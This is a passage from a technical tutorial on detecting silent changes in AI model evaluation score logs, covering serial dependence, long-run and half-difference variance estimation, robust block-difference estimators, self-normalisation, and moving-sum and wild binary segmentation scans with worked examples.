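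Testers can create serial dependence themselves. In the earlier example of a model that scores 70% on 100 fresh questions, the choice of questions contributed 0.0016 of the score's total variance of 0.0021. If the tester runs the test daily but draws new questions only once a week, all runs in a week use the same questions, so their scores have a correlation of 0.0016/0.0021 ≈ 0.76.

Rolling averages have an even stronger effect. If a dashboard plots the average of the last seven daily scores, neighbouring points share six of their seven scores and have a correlation of 6/7 ≈ 0.86, even if the scores are independent. Chauvin and colleagues compare two adjacent 24-sample windows every hour, so successive comparisons overlap even more. With independent samples, the signed difference between the two windows would have a correlation of 45/48 ≈ 0.94 from one hour to the next.

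### What is known about its size

Nobody seems to have published autocorrelation coefficients for a log of AI scores. The 1.7 million responses that Chauvin and colleagues collected would be an obvious place to measure them. The closest published work is Tschisgale and Wulff's *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026). They asked a dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, and averaged each set of ten scores.

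Tschisgale and Wulff then split this series into waves of different lengths. Six wavelengths, between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days, passed their significance threshold and accounted for 20.3% of the variance. They suggest that providers may lower quality when their servers are busy, for instance by sending requests to compressed models. Anthropic denies doing this with Claude, writing in its postmortem that "we never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load", but the study was of an OpenAI model.

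The study's figures give little support for a real rhythm. Tschisgale and Wulff tested about 88 wavelengths at the 5% level, so about four would pass by chance, and the six that passed are not unusual. The variance of the series also looks like that of independent answers. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.260²/10 ≈ 0.0068. Calculated from the paper's numbers, the variance of the whole series was about 0.0069, whereas a real rhythm of the reported size would have raised it to about 0.008. Serial dependence was probably weak in this log, which covers only one question put to one model.

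Several studies report high correlations of a different kind. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated attempts at the same coding question. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same answer by judges, AI models that score another model's answers, gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. These correlations arise because a hard question stays hard, however far apart the attempts are. They matter for a tester who pools individual answers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that treating repeated answers to one question as independent gives unreliable p-values, and it averages the answers to each question first. In a log of scores on fixed questions, the difficulty of the questions adds no noise.

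### Why the usual tests fail

A z-test divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation it would have if the runs were independent. For the constant log of twelve runs in the first section (81, 82, 82, 81, 81, 81, 80, 79, 78, 78, 78, 79), this test gave a "fall" of more than three standard deviations.

A permutation test reports a change in this log where there was none, even though it makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. The test shuffles the runs, as Model Equality Testing shuffles answers. Twelve runs can be divided into two groups of six in 924 ways. The first six runs happen to have the six highest scores, so only the actual division and its mirror image give a difference of 2.67 points. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least this large, which is 2/924, or about 0.2%.

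The test goes wrong because it assumes the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same scores is equally likely if nothing has changed. With serial dependence, smooth orders are more likely than jumbled ones. Shuffling destroys the slow waves, so the test compares the real log with logs that the endpoint would rarely produce. A small p-value then shows only that the order matters, which could be due to either a change or serial dependence.

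The permutation test in log probability tracking makes the same assumption. It was reasonable in the laboratory, where Chauvin and colleagues mixed their prompts with randomly chosen traffic in every batch, but the traffic on a live endpoint is not guaranteed to be random.

### The noise level of a segment

To allow for serial dependence, an analyst needs to know how strongly the noise in one run goes together with the noise k runs later. The autocovariance

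g(k) = E[e_t e_{t+k}]

is the average product of the two noise values. If the noise is stationary, it depends only on the distance k and not on the date. At distance zero it is the ordinary variance, g(0), and dividing g(k) by g(0) gives the correlation at distance k.

Now add up the noise in a segment of L runs. The variance of the sum is the total of the autocovariances over all pairs of runs, counting each run paired with itself. For example, if g(0) = 4, g(1) = 2 and g(2) = 1, the pairs for three runs are:

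| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Run 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Run 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The nine entries add up to 22, which is the variance of the sum of the three runs. Dividing that sum by √3 divides its variance by 3, giving 22/3 ≈ 7.33. Independent runs with the same variance would give 4.

In a grid for L runs, g(0) appears L times on the diagonal, and each g(k) appears L − k times on either side of it. Dividing the total by L gives the segment-length noise level:

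s_L² = Var((e_1 + … + e_L)/√L) = g(0) + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) g(k),

where k runs from 1 to L − 1. McGonigle and Cho (2022), in *Robust multiscale estimation of time-average variance for time series segmentation*, call this the scale-dependent time-average variance constant, or TAVC. As L grows, the factor 1 − k/L approaches 1 for every fixed k. If the autocovariances shrink quickly enough, s_L² approaches the long-run variance:

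s_∞² = g(0) + 2 Σ g(k),

with k now running from 1 to infinity.

For a seven-day rolling average of independent daily scores, the long-run variance is seven times the variance of a single plotted point. If each score has variance σ², each point has variance σ²/7. Two points k days apart share 7 − k scores, so their covariance is g(k) = σ²(7 − k)/49 for k up to 6 and zero after that. Summing these covariances over all positive and negative lags gives a long-run variance of σ². An analyst who uses the single-point variance in a z-test on long stretches of the plotted line will therefore get z-statistics about √7 ≈ 2.6 times too large. Using the raw scores is better.

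### The variance of a difference

A test for a shift compares two averages, so it needs the variance of a difference, not a sum. Let A be the sum of the noise in the first half of a segment and B the sum in the second half, where each half has G = L/2 runs. The moving sum test multiplies the difference between the halves' averages by √(G/2). When the signal is constant, the result equals (B − A)/√L. We write d_L² for its variance.

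For any A and B, the variances of A + B and B − A add up to twice the variance of A plus twice the variance of B. Each half has a variance of G s_G², so the total is 4G s_G², or 2L s_G². Dividing by L gives s_L² + d_L² = 2s_G², and therefore

d_L² = 2s_{L/2}² − s_L².

If the runs are independent, all these quantities equal g(0). With positive dependence, the end of the first half and the start of the second tend to be high or low together. This shared variation cancels when one half is subtracted from the other, so d_L² is smaller than s_L², with s_L² − d_L² = 4Cov(A, B)/L. Only runs near the boundary contribute much to the covariance, so it levels off as the segment grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/L. McGonigle and Cho prove this and design their estimator to recover d_L². The gap can still be large in short segments.

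### Two worked examples

McGonigle and Cho illustrate the problem with two kinds of noise, both built from independent random shocks W_t with a variance of 1. They use windows of 30 runs, so L is 60.

In the first, an autoregressive process or AR(1), each noise value keeps 90% of the previous one and adds a new shock:

e_t = 0.9e_{t−1} + W_t.

The variance satisfies g(0) = 0.81g(0) + 1, so g(0) = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26. Increasing the lag by one run multiplies the autocovariance by 0.9, so g(k) = 5.26 × 0.9^k. The long-run variance is 1/(1 − 0.9)² = 100. The formula for s_L² gives 69.8 for 30 runs and 84.2 for 60, so d_60² = 2 × 69.8 − 84.2 ≈ 55.3 (using unrounded values).

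In the second, a moving-average process or MA(1), each shock is mostly undone one run later:

e_t = W_t − 0.9W_{t−1}.

Here g(0) = 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, g(1) = −0.9, and all later autocovariances are zero. The long-run variance is 1.81 − 1.8 = 0.01. At finite lengths s_L² = 0.01 + 1.8/L, which gives 0.07 for 30 runs and 0.04 for 60, so d_60² = 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.10. A log could have a milder form of this negative dependence if the tester divides a pool of questions into seven sets and uses one a day, because a hard set on Monday leaves easier ones for the rest of the week.

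Suppose an analyst compares two windows of 30 runs and reports a change if the statistic exceeds three standard deviations. For bell-shaped noise, the table gives the probability of a false alarm at one fixed point in the log and the probability of detecting a shift that occurs exactly between the windows. The shift is 7 points for the AR(1) noise and 0.3 points for the MA(1) noise.

| Variance the analyst uses | AR(1): value | False alarm | Detection | MA(1): value | False alarm | Detection |
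|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, g(0) | 5.26 | 35% | over 99% | 1.81 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Long-run variance | 100 | 0.005% | 35% | 0.01 | 34% | over 99% |
| Segment-length noise level, s_60² | 84.2 | 0.02% | 48% | 0.04 | 6% | 96% |
| Half-difference variance, d_60² | 55.3 | 0.3% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.3% | 75% |

Only the last row has the false-alarm rate that a threshold of three standard deviations should give. With the AR(1) noise, using the long-run variance makes the statistic about a quarter too small, so the test misses more than half of the shifts it would detect with the correct variance. With the MA(1) noise, using the long-run variance makes the statistic √10 ≈ 3.2 times too large, and a third of all comparisons give a false alarm.

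McGonigle and Cho confirmed the false alarms in simulations. They generated 1,000 logs of 1,000 runs each, with this MA(1) noise and no changes. When they scaled the statistics by the true long-run variance, the moving sum test and wild binary segmentation each reported a change in every log. With AR(1) noise, each method reported a change in at most 0.1% of logs, although the moving sum test was meant to allow false alarms in 5%.

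The evidence that scaling by the long-run variance misses real shifts is weaker. In the AR(1) simulations with real changes, the jumps were more than four times the standard deviation of a single run, large enough to detect even with the long-run variance. But the paper shows one log, with changes after runs 200 and 260, in which the statistic stays below the threshold near both changes when scaled by the long-run variance and exceeds it when scaled by the segment-length estimate.

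### When one figure is enough

For long segments, the formulas above give an approximation for the half-difference variance:

d_L² ≈ s_∞² − (6/L) Σ k g(k).

The correction is small if the segment is long or the dependence fades quickly. For AR(1) noise with coefficient a, the correction is below 10% of the long-run variance once the segment length L exceeds about 60a/(1 − a²). A 10% error in the variance changes the statistic by about 5%, which most testers could accept.

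| Noise | Shortest segment for an error below 10% |
|---|---|
| AR(1), coefficient 0.2 | 13 runs |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.5 | 40 runs |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.9 | 284 runs |
| MA(1), coefficient −0.9 | 5,400 runs |

The time a segment covers depends on the testing schedule. If hourly runs follow an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.9, a segment of 284 runs lasts about twelve days. It would fit within a fault that lasts a month, but not within Claude Code's four-day change to the system prompt, which would leave at most 96 hourly runs on one side of the comparison. If a tester sampled the same endpoint once a day, the correlation between neighbouring runs would be only 0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08, and a single noise estimate would be adequate for almost any segment length.

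Even a low correlation between neighbouring scores can matter, however. In the fixed set of 100 questions from the previous section, the randomness of the answers gives each score a variance of 5 (in squared points). Suppose server load adds a slow fluctuation with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 from run to run. Because the randomness of the answers is independent between runs, the correlation between neighbouring scores is only 0.9/6 = 0.15. But averaging reduces the independent part much faster than the slow part. The variance of a single run is 6, the half-difference variance for two windows of 30 runs is 15.5, and the long-run variance is 24. A z-test that used the single-run variance and a threshold of three standard deviations would give false alarms in about 6% of comparisons instead of 0.3%, while using the long-run variance would make the statistic about 20% too small.

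## Estimating the noise level when the mean may have shifted

To judge whether two averages differ by more than noise, an analyst has to estimate the noise level from the same log. If the average score shifted somewhere in that log, an ordinary variance estimate counts the shift as noise. Removing the shift first would fix this, but requires knowing where it is.

In the twelve-run log from the first section, the noise has a variance of 2.17, but the scores have a variance of 11.17. The 6-point fall puts half of the runs 3 points above the overall average and half 3 points below it, which adds 3² = 9 to the variance. If the analyst treats the runs as independent, the fall is 7.1 standard deviations with the correct variance but 3.1 with the inflated one.

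Estimates of the long-run variance can be inflated even more. They add up products of pairs of scores at many distances from each other, and a shift affects almost all of these products. In a log of 100 independent runs with a noise variance of 5 and a 3-point fall after run 50, a standard estimate that includes distances of up to 9 runs, with linearly shrinking weights, averages about 25. Chan (2021), in *Optimal Difference-based Variance Estimators in Time Series*, tried such an estimate on simulated series of 200 values whose level jumped and later returned, as it would after a fault and its repair. Larger jumps did not reliably make detection more likely, because the noise estimate grew too.

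### Squared differences between blocks

McGonigle and Cho start from differences between neighbouring stretches of the log, most of which a shift leaves untouched. For an even segment length L, the first steps are:

1. Cut the log into consecutive blocks of G = L/2 runs.
2. Calculate the average score X̄_j of each block.
3. For each pair of neighbouring blocks, calculate ξ_j = G(X̄_j − X̄_{j−1})²/2.

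Each ξ_j is the square of the moving sum statistic at the boundary between the two blocks. If the signal is constant, the expected value of ξ_j is therefore d_L², the half-difference variance from the previous section, whatever the serial dependence.

A shift of δ points that falls exactly on a block boundary changes one of the differences and adds Gδ²/2 to its expected square. If the shift falls inside a block, that block's expected average lies between the old and new levels, so the differences on both sides of it change. In either case, the remaining differences contain only noise. With blocks of 10 runs, a 3-point shift adds 45 to the expected square of one difference if it falls on a boundary, or 11.25 to each of two if it falls in the middle of a block.

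The plain average of the squared differences is still a poor estimate when the blocks are long. It averages only about n/G squared differences, so one shift on a block boundary raises it by about G²δ²/(2n). *Adaptive Ridge-Regularized Hotelling Change-Point Tests for Functional Data* (2026) gives a similar condition for a related estimator, whose contamination vanishes if the square of the bandwidth becomes small compared with the length of the series. The longest blocks that McGonigle and Cho recommend have about 1.25√n runs. At that length, a 3-point shift adds about 7 to the average, however long the log is.

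### Limiting the influence of a shift

The average of the ξ_j is the number u for which the deviations ξ_j − u add up to zero. McGonigle and Cho keep this equation but limit how much any single deviation can count. They use a function that the statistician Olivier Catoni proposed in 2012:

φ(x) = −ln(1 − x + x²/2) for x between 0 and 1,

φ(x) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for x above 1,

and φ(−x) = −φ(x). Near zero φ(x) is almost equal to x, so small deviations count in full. The noise estimate is the u that solves

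Σ φ(v(ξ_j − u)) = 0.

The sum never increases as u grows, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval. The solution cannot be negative, because it lies between the smallest and the largest ξ_j. Some other estimators of the long-run variance produce negative values when the true value is close to zero.

The tuning constant v determines where the limit takes effect. Any squared difference more than 1/v above u counts the same, whether it is slightly or enormously larger. A very small v gives almost the plain average, and a large v limits more of the data. McGonigle and Cho set

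v = √(G/n)/ξ̄,

where ξ̄ is a rough first estimate of the noise level. They offer two choices for it. One is the average of the middle half of the squared differences, and the other is 2.125 times their median. The factor is needed because squared differences are skewed. For bell-shaped noise their median is only about 0.455 of their mean, which would call for a factor of 2.2. The middle-half average has no such correction and comes out at roughly half the true level, so it gives a larger v and usually a lower noise estimate. That makes both correct detections and false alarms more likely.

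If the first block starts at an unlucky run, several shifts can affect many of the differences. McGonigle and Cho therefore repeat the calculation with the first block starting at each run from 1 to G, and take the median of the G solutions.

### A worked example

Suppose a log has 100 runs, and the noise is independent with a variance of 5, as for the fixed set of 100 questions in an earlier section. The expected score falls from 70 to 67 after run 50. With L = 20, there are ten blocks of ten runs. Made-up averages for them are:

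| Block | Average score | Difference from previous block | ξ = 10 × difference²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.7 | | |
| 2 | 70.4 | +0.7 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 69.0 | −1.4 | 9.80 |
| 4 | 69.9 | +0.9 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 70.2 | +0.3 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 66.1 | −4.1 | 84.05 |
| 7 | 68.1 | +2.0 | 20.00 |
| 8 | 67.6 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 67.2 | −0.4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 67.3 | +0.1 | 0.05 |

The nine squared differences add up to 122.9, so their average is 13.7, while their median is 2.45. Without the fall, the difference at block 6 would have been −1.1 and the average would have been 5.0.

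For the robust solution with the median-based choice, ξ̄ = 2.125 × 2.45 ≈ 5.2 and v = √(10/100)/5.2 ≈ 0.061, so 1/v is about 16.5. At u = 6, the value 84.05 is 78 above u. Multiplying by v gives 4.7, which φ reduces to 0.69. The values 20 and 9.8 contribute 0.67 and 0.23, so the three values above u contribute 1.59 in total. The six values below u contribute −1.60, so the sum is close to zero, and the exact solution is 5.97. If the fall had been 30 points, the solution would have been the same, but the plain average would have been about 540.

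The moving sum statistic at run 50 is √84.05 ≈ 9.2 before scaling. The last column of this table gives that value divided by the square root of each noise estimate.

| Noise estimate | Value | Scaled statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Median | 2.45 | 5.9 |
| 2.125 × median | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Robust, with the middle-half average in v | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Robust, with the median in v | 6.0 | 3.8 |
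| True noise level | 5.0 | 4.1 |

A threshold of three standard deviations would detect the fall with either robust estimate, but not with the plain average. The uncorrected median would also detect it, but would cause many false alarms elsewhere. In bell-shaped noise, it typically lowers the threshold from three standard deviations to two, which raises the false-alarm rate of a single comparison from 0.3% to about 4%.

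The corrected median happens to come closest to the true value in this example, but its correction factor is right only if the block averages have a bell-shaped distribution. The robust solution needs no such factor in a long log, because v shrinks as n grows and the solution approaches the average of the uncontaminated differences.

### The theorem

McGonigle and Cho prove that their estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the log grows. Let d̂_L² be the estimate, q the number of change points, and r the number of finite moments of the random shocks that make up the noise (moment r is the average of the r-th power of a shock's size). The estimation error |d̂_L² − d_L²| is at most of the order

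√(Lq/n) + max{(L/n)^((r−2)/(r+2)), √(L ln n/n)}.

The first term comes from the shifts. Quadrupling either the segment length or the number of change points doubles it, and quadrupling the length of the log halves it. The other terms come from the randomness of the squared differences. Extreme values slow the convergence only if r is below 6, since otherwise the term with the logarithm is the larger of the two. The theorem omits the constants, so a tester cannot use it to calculate the error in a particular log. It also requires v to grow with √q, a condition the practical formula leaves out because q is not known in advance.

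The gap between d_L² and s_L², which shrinks as 1/L, is a separate error that matters only to an analyst who wants s_L² itself.

Because the estimation error grows with L, McGonigle and Cho stop estimating at a maximum length of

M = ⌊2.5√n⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For longer segments they reuse the estimate at M. This is harmless if the noise level has nearly stopped changing by then, but strong dependence can take longer to level off. In a log of 1,000 runs, M is 79, and the longest even length is 78. For the AR(1) noise with a coefficient of 0.9 from the previous section, d_78² is about 64, whereas a segment of 300 runs needs about 90. Reusing the shorter segment's value makes the statistic about 19% too large.

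### Do test scores meet the assumptions?

The theorem assumes that the shocks have finite moments of some order above four. Accuracy always meets this condition because it lies between 0 and 100. Log probabilities have no lower limit, though in practice an endpoint returns only the highest few.

It also assumes that the noise is a linear process, a weighted sum of independent shocks from the present and the past:

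e_t = a_0η_t + a_1η_{t−1} + a_2η_{t−2} + …

The weight a_k may be at most a constant times (k + 1)^(−β), with β above 2.5. With β just above 2.5, the limit for a shock from ten runs ago is about 1/400 of the limit for a new one. All stable AR(1) noise meets this condition, since its weights shrink by a constant factor with each run. A fixed daily cycle in an hourly log violates it because the cycle never fades.

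Independent scores from an unchanged endpoint are a linear process with only one weight. But if heavy traffic lowers the probability of a right answer from 80% to 50%, the noise around the score also grows, and a linear process does not describe this exactly. This is probably not a serious problem. McGonigle and Cho use linearity to simplify their proof, and their simulations include a non-linear process. Dette, Schüler and Vetter (2018), in *Multiscale change point detection for dependent data*, and Chan prove results for related estimators without assuming linearity, as long as the influence of old shocks fades quickly enough.

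The assumption of stationary noise is harder to meet. When accuracy is measured on 100 fresh questions, a fall from 80% to 50% raises its variance from 16 to 25 squared percentage points. A large silent change therefore alters the noise as well as the mean, and a single noise estimate for the whole log falls between the levels before and after the change. A later section describes a version for noise that changes over time.

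Finally, the long-run variance has to stay above some positive number. If the model gets each question always right or always wrong, every ξ_j is zero except near a shift, and the formula for v divides by zero. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026), which estimates a long-run variance from blocks of zeros and ones, allows a positive fallback value when the estimate is zero. For a test of 100 questions, a tester could set the fallback to 0.25 squared points, the variance from one question that the model gets right half the time.

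### How long the log has to be

In a log of 100 daily runs, M is 25. The longest segment with its own estimate has 24 runs, and blocks of 12 runs give only seven squared differences. The table shows how slowly this improves. The typical error is a rough guide, calculated for the plain average over all starting points, assuming independent, bell-shaped noise and no shifts.

| Runs in the log | M | Squared differences at the longest even length | Typical error of the noise estimate |
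|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 7 | 40% |
| 256 | 40 | 11 | 32% |
| 365 | 47 | 14 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 79 | 24 | 23% |
| 2,160 (90 days of hourly runs) | 116 | 36 | 19% |

If the estimated noise variance is 40% too low, a threshold of three estimated standard deviations gives a false alarm in 2% of single comparisons instead of 0.3%.

The recommended scanning settings make the problem worse for short logs. For logs of fewer than 1,000 runs, McGonigle and Cho set the smallest bandwidth, the length of each window in the moving sum test, to 20 runs. The shortest segment is then 40 runs, which is also their minimum for wild binary segmentation. M reaches 40 only when the log has 256 runs. In a log of 100 runs, the method would therefore lose its distinguishing feature, a separate noise estimate for each segment length, and use the same estimate for every segment.

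That may not matter much for daily logs, where serial dependence is often weak. With AR(1) noise and a coefficient of 0.5, applying the 24-run value to longer segments makes the statistic at most about 7% too large. The small number of squared differences is a bigger problem.

Even in longer logs, the moving sum test makes little use of separate noise estimates. In the simulations with 1,000 runs, the bandwidths are 30, 60, 90 and 150, so the segments have 60, 120, 180 and 300 runs. Only the 60-run segments are below the cap of 79, whereas wild binary segmentation can use every even length from 60 to 78.

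The shortest series in McGonigle and Cho's simulations has 500 observations. They also analysed 323 monthly changes in house prices, but used lower detection thresholds than usual because the series was short. For evaluation logs, about 250 runs is a reasonable minimum at the recommended settings. Daily tests take more than eight months to produce that many, and hourly tests take about eleven days, though hourly scores are likely to be more strongly correlated.

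A tester with a shorter log could assume a simple form of dependence. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) fits an autoregressive model to the differences between successive values, X_t − X_{t−1}. One shift affects only one of these differences, so 100 runs provide 98 unaffected differences. The formulas in the previous section would then give d_L² for any length, but its accuracy would depend on how well the autoregressive model fits. The tester could also split the log into three parts and take the median of their noise estimates, but *A Robust Method for Shift Detection in Time Series* (2015) found that this makes underestimation worse in short series and so produces more false alarms.

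### Long-run variance from differences

Other methods use differences to estimate a single long-run variance. Dette and colleagues take the plain average of the same squared block differences, with one block length that grows like the cube root of n. In their simulations with 1,000 values, each block has 10. With such short blocks, a 3-point shift adds at most 45/99 ≈ 0.5 to the average, so the average needs no protection against outliers. They prove that the error of the estimated standard deviation shrinks like n^(−1/3). *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) shows that a similar estimate of the variance converges at the same rate when the mean drifts gradually.

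However, short blocks cannot capture slow fluctuations. For the AR(1) noise with a coefficient of 0.9, blocks of 10 runs measure d_20², which is about 18, while the long-run variance is 100. Scaling comparisons of very long segments by this estimate would make the statistics about 2.3 times too large.

Chan combines scores that lie further apart:

D_t = 0.1942X_t + 0.2809X_{t−h} + 0.3832X_{t−2h} − 0.8582X_{t−3h}.

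The four weights add up to zero, so a constant level cancels. For each distance k below a limit ℓ, the estimator averages the products of D values that are k apart, multiplies the average by 1 − (k/ℓ)², and adds up the results. The spacing h is 2ℓ, which keeps the four scores far enough apart that their correlation hardly distorts the result. If the mean is constant and both methods use linearly shrinking weights, the best earlier estimator based on block differences has 1.71 times the mean squared error of this estimator in long series.

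Chan regards the use of neighbouring blocks as a flaw because correlation across their boundary distorts an estimate of the long-run variance. The moving sum test also compares neighbouring windows, so the same correlation affects its statistic, and using neighbouring blocks to estimate the noise is therefore an advantage. Chan's estimator is better for long segments, where the long-run variance is the right quantity to estimate, but it needs a fairly long log because each D_t spans 31 runs when ℓ = 5.

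*Difference-Based High-Dimensional Long-Run Covariance Matrix Estimation for Mean-shift Time Series* (2026) and *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) apply such differences to many series at once, which could suit a tester who keeps a separate log for each subject. But *Difference-based covariance matrix estimate in time series nonparametric regression* (2023) points out that Chan's approach does not apply to non-stationary noise.

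### Self-normalisation

An analyst can also avoid estimating the noise level altogether. Zhao, Jiang and Shao (2021), in *Segmenting Time Series via Self-Normalization*, divide the squared difference between two averages by a quantity from the same data that grows in proportion to the noise. For a possible change after run k, the statistic is

T(k) = D(k)²/V(k),

where D(k) is the difference between the averages before and after run k, multiplied by k(n − k)/n^(3/2). To calculate V(k), they split each side of run k at every possible point, compare the averages of the two pieces, and add up the weighted squares of the differences. If the noise doubles, its contributions to both D(k)² and V(k) are multiplied by four, so the noise level cancels.

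V(k) requires no block length, but it does not estimate the noise level accurately, and it remains random however long the log is. Jiang, Zhu and Shao (2023), in *Two-Sample and Change-Point Inference for Non-Euclidean Valued Time Series*, describe this deliberate use of an inconsistent variance estimate as the core of the method. The detection threshold has to allow for the extra randomness, and Chan warns that this approach may reduce power.

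A second shift can also hide the first. In a noise-free log with four scores of 80, then four of 74, then four of 80 again, D(4)² is 5.33 at the first change. The later return to 80 makes the averages on the right-hand side differ, so V(4) is 2.75 and T(4) is only 1.9. Without that return, V(4) would be zero and T(4) infinite. Making the fall ten times larger would leave T(4) unchanged, because its numerator and denominator would both grow a hundredfold.

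For this reason, self-normalisation fails with ordinary binary segmentation, which starts by testing the whole log. Zhao and colleagues calculate the statistic in many nested windows around each candidate point, so that some windows contain only one change. Jiang and colleagues combine self-normalisation with wild binary segmentation, which searches many shorter intervals. Either method could be used to check an evaluation log when an alarm depends heavily on the block length or v.

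## Scanning a log with moving sums and wild binary segmentation

After estimating the noise at each segment length, an analyst decides which stretches of the log to compare. The moving sum test and wild binary segmentation use the same statistic but choose the stretches differently.

### The CUSUM statistic

Take the runs from s + 1 to e and a candidate change after run k, somewhere between them. The CUSUM statistic (short for cumulative sum) is

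T(s, k, e) = √((k − s)(e − k)/(e − s)) × (average of runs s + 1 to k − average of runs k + 1 to e).

The square root makes different splits comparable. If runs are independent with variance σ², the difference between the averages of a and b runs has variance σ²(a + b)/(ab), so multiplying it by √(ab/(a + b)) gives a variance of σ² for every split.

For the twelve-run log from the first section, whose expected score falls by 6 points after run 6, the statistic over the whole log is:

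| Split after run | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 7.33 | 7.35 | 8.20 | 10.39 | 9.37 | 9.19 | 8.00 |

The largest value is at the true change. Fryzlewicz (2014) notes in *Wild Binary Segmentation for Multiple Change-Point Detection* that the split with the largest absolute value is also where a single step fits the scores best by least squares. In this log, the squared deviations from the overall average add up to 134. A step after run 6 removes T² = 108 of that and leaves 26, which is the sum of the squared noise values.

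To decide whether a value of T is too large to be noise, the analyst divides it by the noise level for a segment of that length and compares the result with a threshold.

### The moving sum test

The moving sum test always puts the same number of runs, the bandwidth G, on each side of the candidate date. The statistic then simplifies to

T_G(k) = √(G/2) × (average of the G runs up to k − average of the next G runs),

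and the test calculates it at every k from G to n − G. This takes little computing. When k moves forward by one run, one score drops out at the back, one crosses from the later window to the earlier one, and one comes in at the front, so only three scores are involved in each update.

With so many comparisons, a threshold of three standard deviations is too low. For a log of 1,000 runs and a bandwidth of 60, at least one comparison would exceed it in nearly half of all unchanged logs. Eichinger and Kirch (2018), in *A MOSUM procedure for the estimation of multiple random change points*, work out how large the maximum of all these statistics tends to be when nothing has changed. For a false-alarm rate of α, their critical value is

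D_n(G, α) = (b + c)/a.

With x = n/G, the three constants are

a = √(2 ln x),

b = 2 ln x + ½ ln ln x + ln(3/2) − ½ ln π,

c = −ln ln(1/√(1 − α)).

For n = 1,000, G = 60 and α = 5%, x is 16.7, which gives a = 2.37, b = 5.98 and c = 3.66. The threshold is (5.98 + 3.66)/2.37 ≈ 4.06. A shorter bandwidth gives a higher threshold because more non-overlapping windows fit into the log, and noise has more chances to produce a large value. *Data Segmentation for Time Series Based on a General Moving Sum Approach* (Kirch and Reckruehm, 2022) derives the same constants as a special case of a formula that also covers changes in several parameters at once.

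The result allows serial dependence, as long as sums of the noise behave like a random walk over long stretches. But it holds in the limit of long logs, where both G and n/G grow. With a bandwidth of G = 150 in a log of n = 1,000 runs, n/G is only 6.7, so the 5% is approximate.

A single change pushes many neighbouring statistics over the threshold. Without noise, T_G rises (or falls) in a straight line for G runs, peaks at the change and returns to zero over the next G runs. McGonigle and Cho report a date only if its statistic exceeds the threshold and is the largest within ηG runs on either side, with η = 0.4. Kirch and Reckruehm report the highest point of each unbroken stretch above the threshold. They ignore stretches shorter than a fixed fraction of G, because a noisy statistic can cross the threshold several times as it rises.

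*The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024), a review, shows how the second rule can report two changes as one. Suppose the expected score falls by 4 points after run 470 and by another 4 after run 500. With G = 60, the expected difference between the two windows is 6 points at every run from 470 to 500. The rule therefore sees one stretch with a flat top and reports a single change, whose date within the flat part depends on noise.

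### A lasting drop

Two made-up logs show the effect of the bandwidth. Each has 1,000 hourly runs, or about six weeks of testing. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 points and follows an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.5. The long-run variance is 9 × (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 27, so the long-run standard deviation is about 5.2 points.

The formulas in an earlier section give a half-difference variance of very nearly 27 − 108/L. Its square root is 5.02 points for a segment of 60 runs and 5.06 for one of 78. McGonigle and Cho stop estimating at 79 runs in a log of this length, so the method would use 5.06 for all longer segments. The calculations below assume that the estimates are exactly right, which would not be true for a real log.

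In log A, the expected score drops by 3 points after run 600 and stays there. The table gives the expected value of the scaled statistic at run 600 for the four bandwidths that McGonigle and Cho use with 1,000 runs.

| Bandwidth G | Threshold | Scaled statistic at run 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.21 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 4.06 | 3.2 |
| 90 | 3.99 | 4.0 |
| 150 | 3.91 | 5.1 |

Noise moves each statistic up or down by about 1. With a bandwidth of 60, the scan would usually miss the drop. With 90 it would find the drop about half the time, and with 150 in almost nine logs out of ten.

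With the default bandwidths in the standard software, the R package "mosum", a tester would miss log A's drop more often than not. According to the package manual (CRAN's *Moving Sum Based Procedures for Changes in the Mean*), the defaults start at 10 runs, each new bandwidth is the sum of the last two, and the sequence stops at n^(2/3), which is 100 here. This gives bandwidths of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 80. At 80, the expected statistic is 3.7, below the threshold of 4.0.

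The bandwidth G can't be too long, because the theory behind the test requires changes to be at least 2G apart so that the two windows never contain more than one. A tester therefore needs a short bandwidth to detect short faults, a long one to detect small, lasting changes, and several of different lengths when it isn't clear which to expect.

### Combining several bandwidths

To merge the results, McGonigle and Cho first accept every date found at the shortest bandwidth. They then go through the longer bandwidths in increasing order and accept a new date only if it is at least ηG runs from every date already accepted. With η = 0.4 and G = 150, the minimum distance is 60 runs.

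This procedure lets false alarms through because it never re-examines a date it has accepted. Each of the four scans has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one could be as high as 20%, though the true figure is lower because the scans share the same noise. The finest scan makes the most comparisons, and the procedure accepts its dates without further checks.

An early false alarm can also displace a correct date. Suppose noise in log A makes the 30-run scan report a change after run 570. The 150-run scan then finds the real drop at run 600, but the two dates are only 30 runs apart, so the procedure keeps 570 and discards 600.

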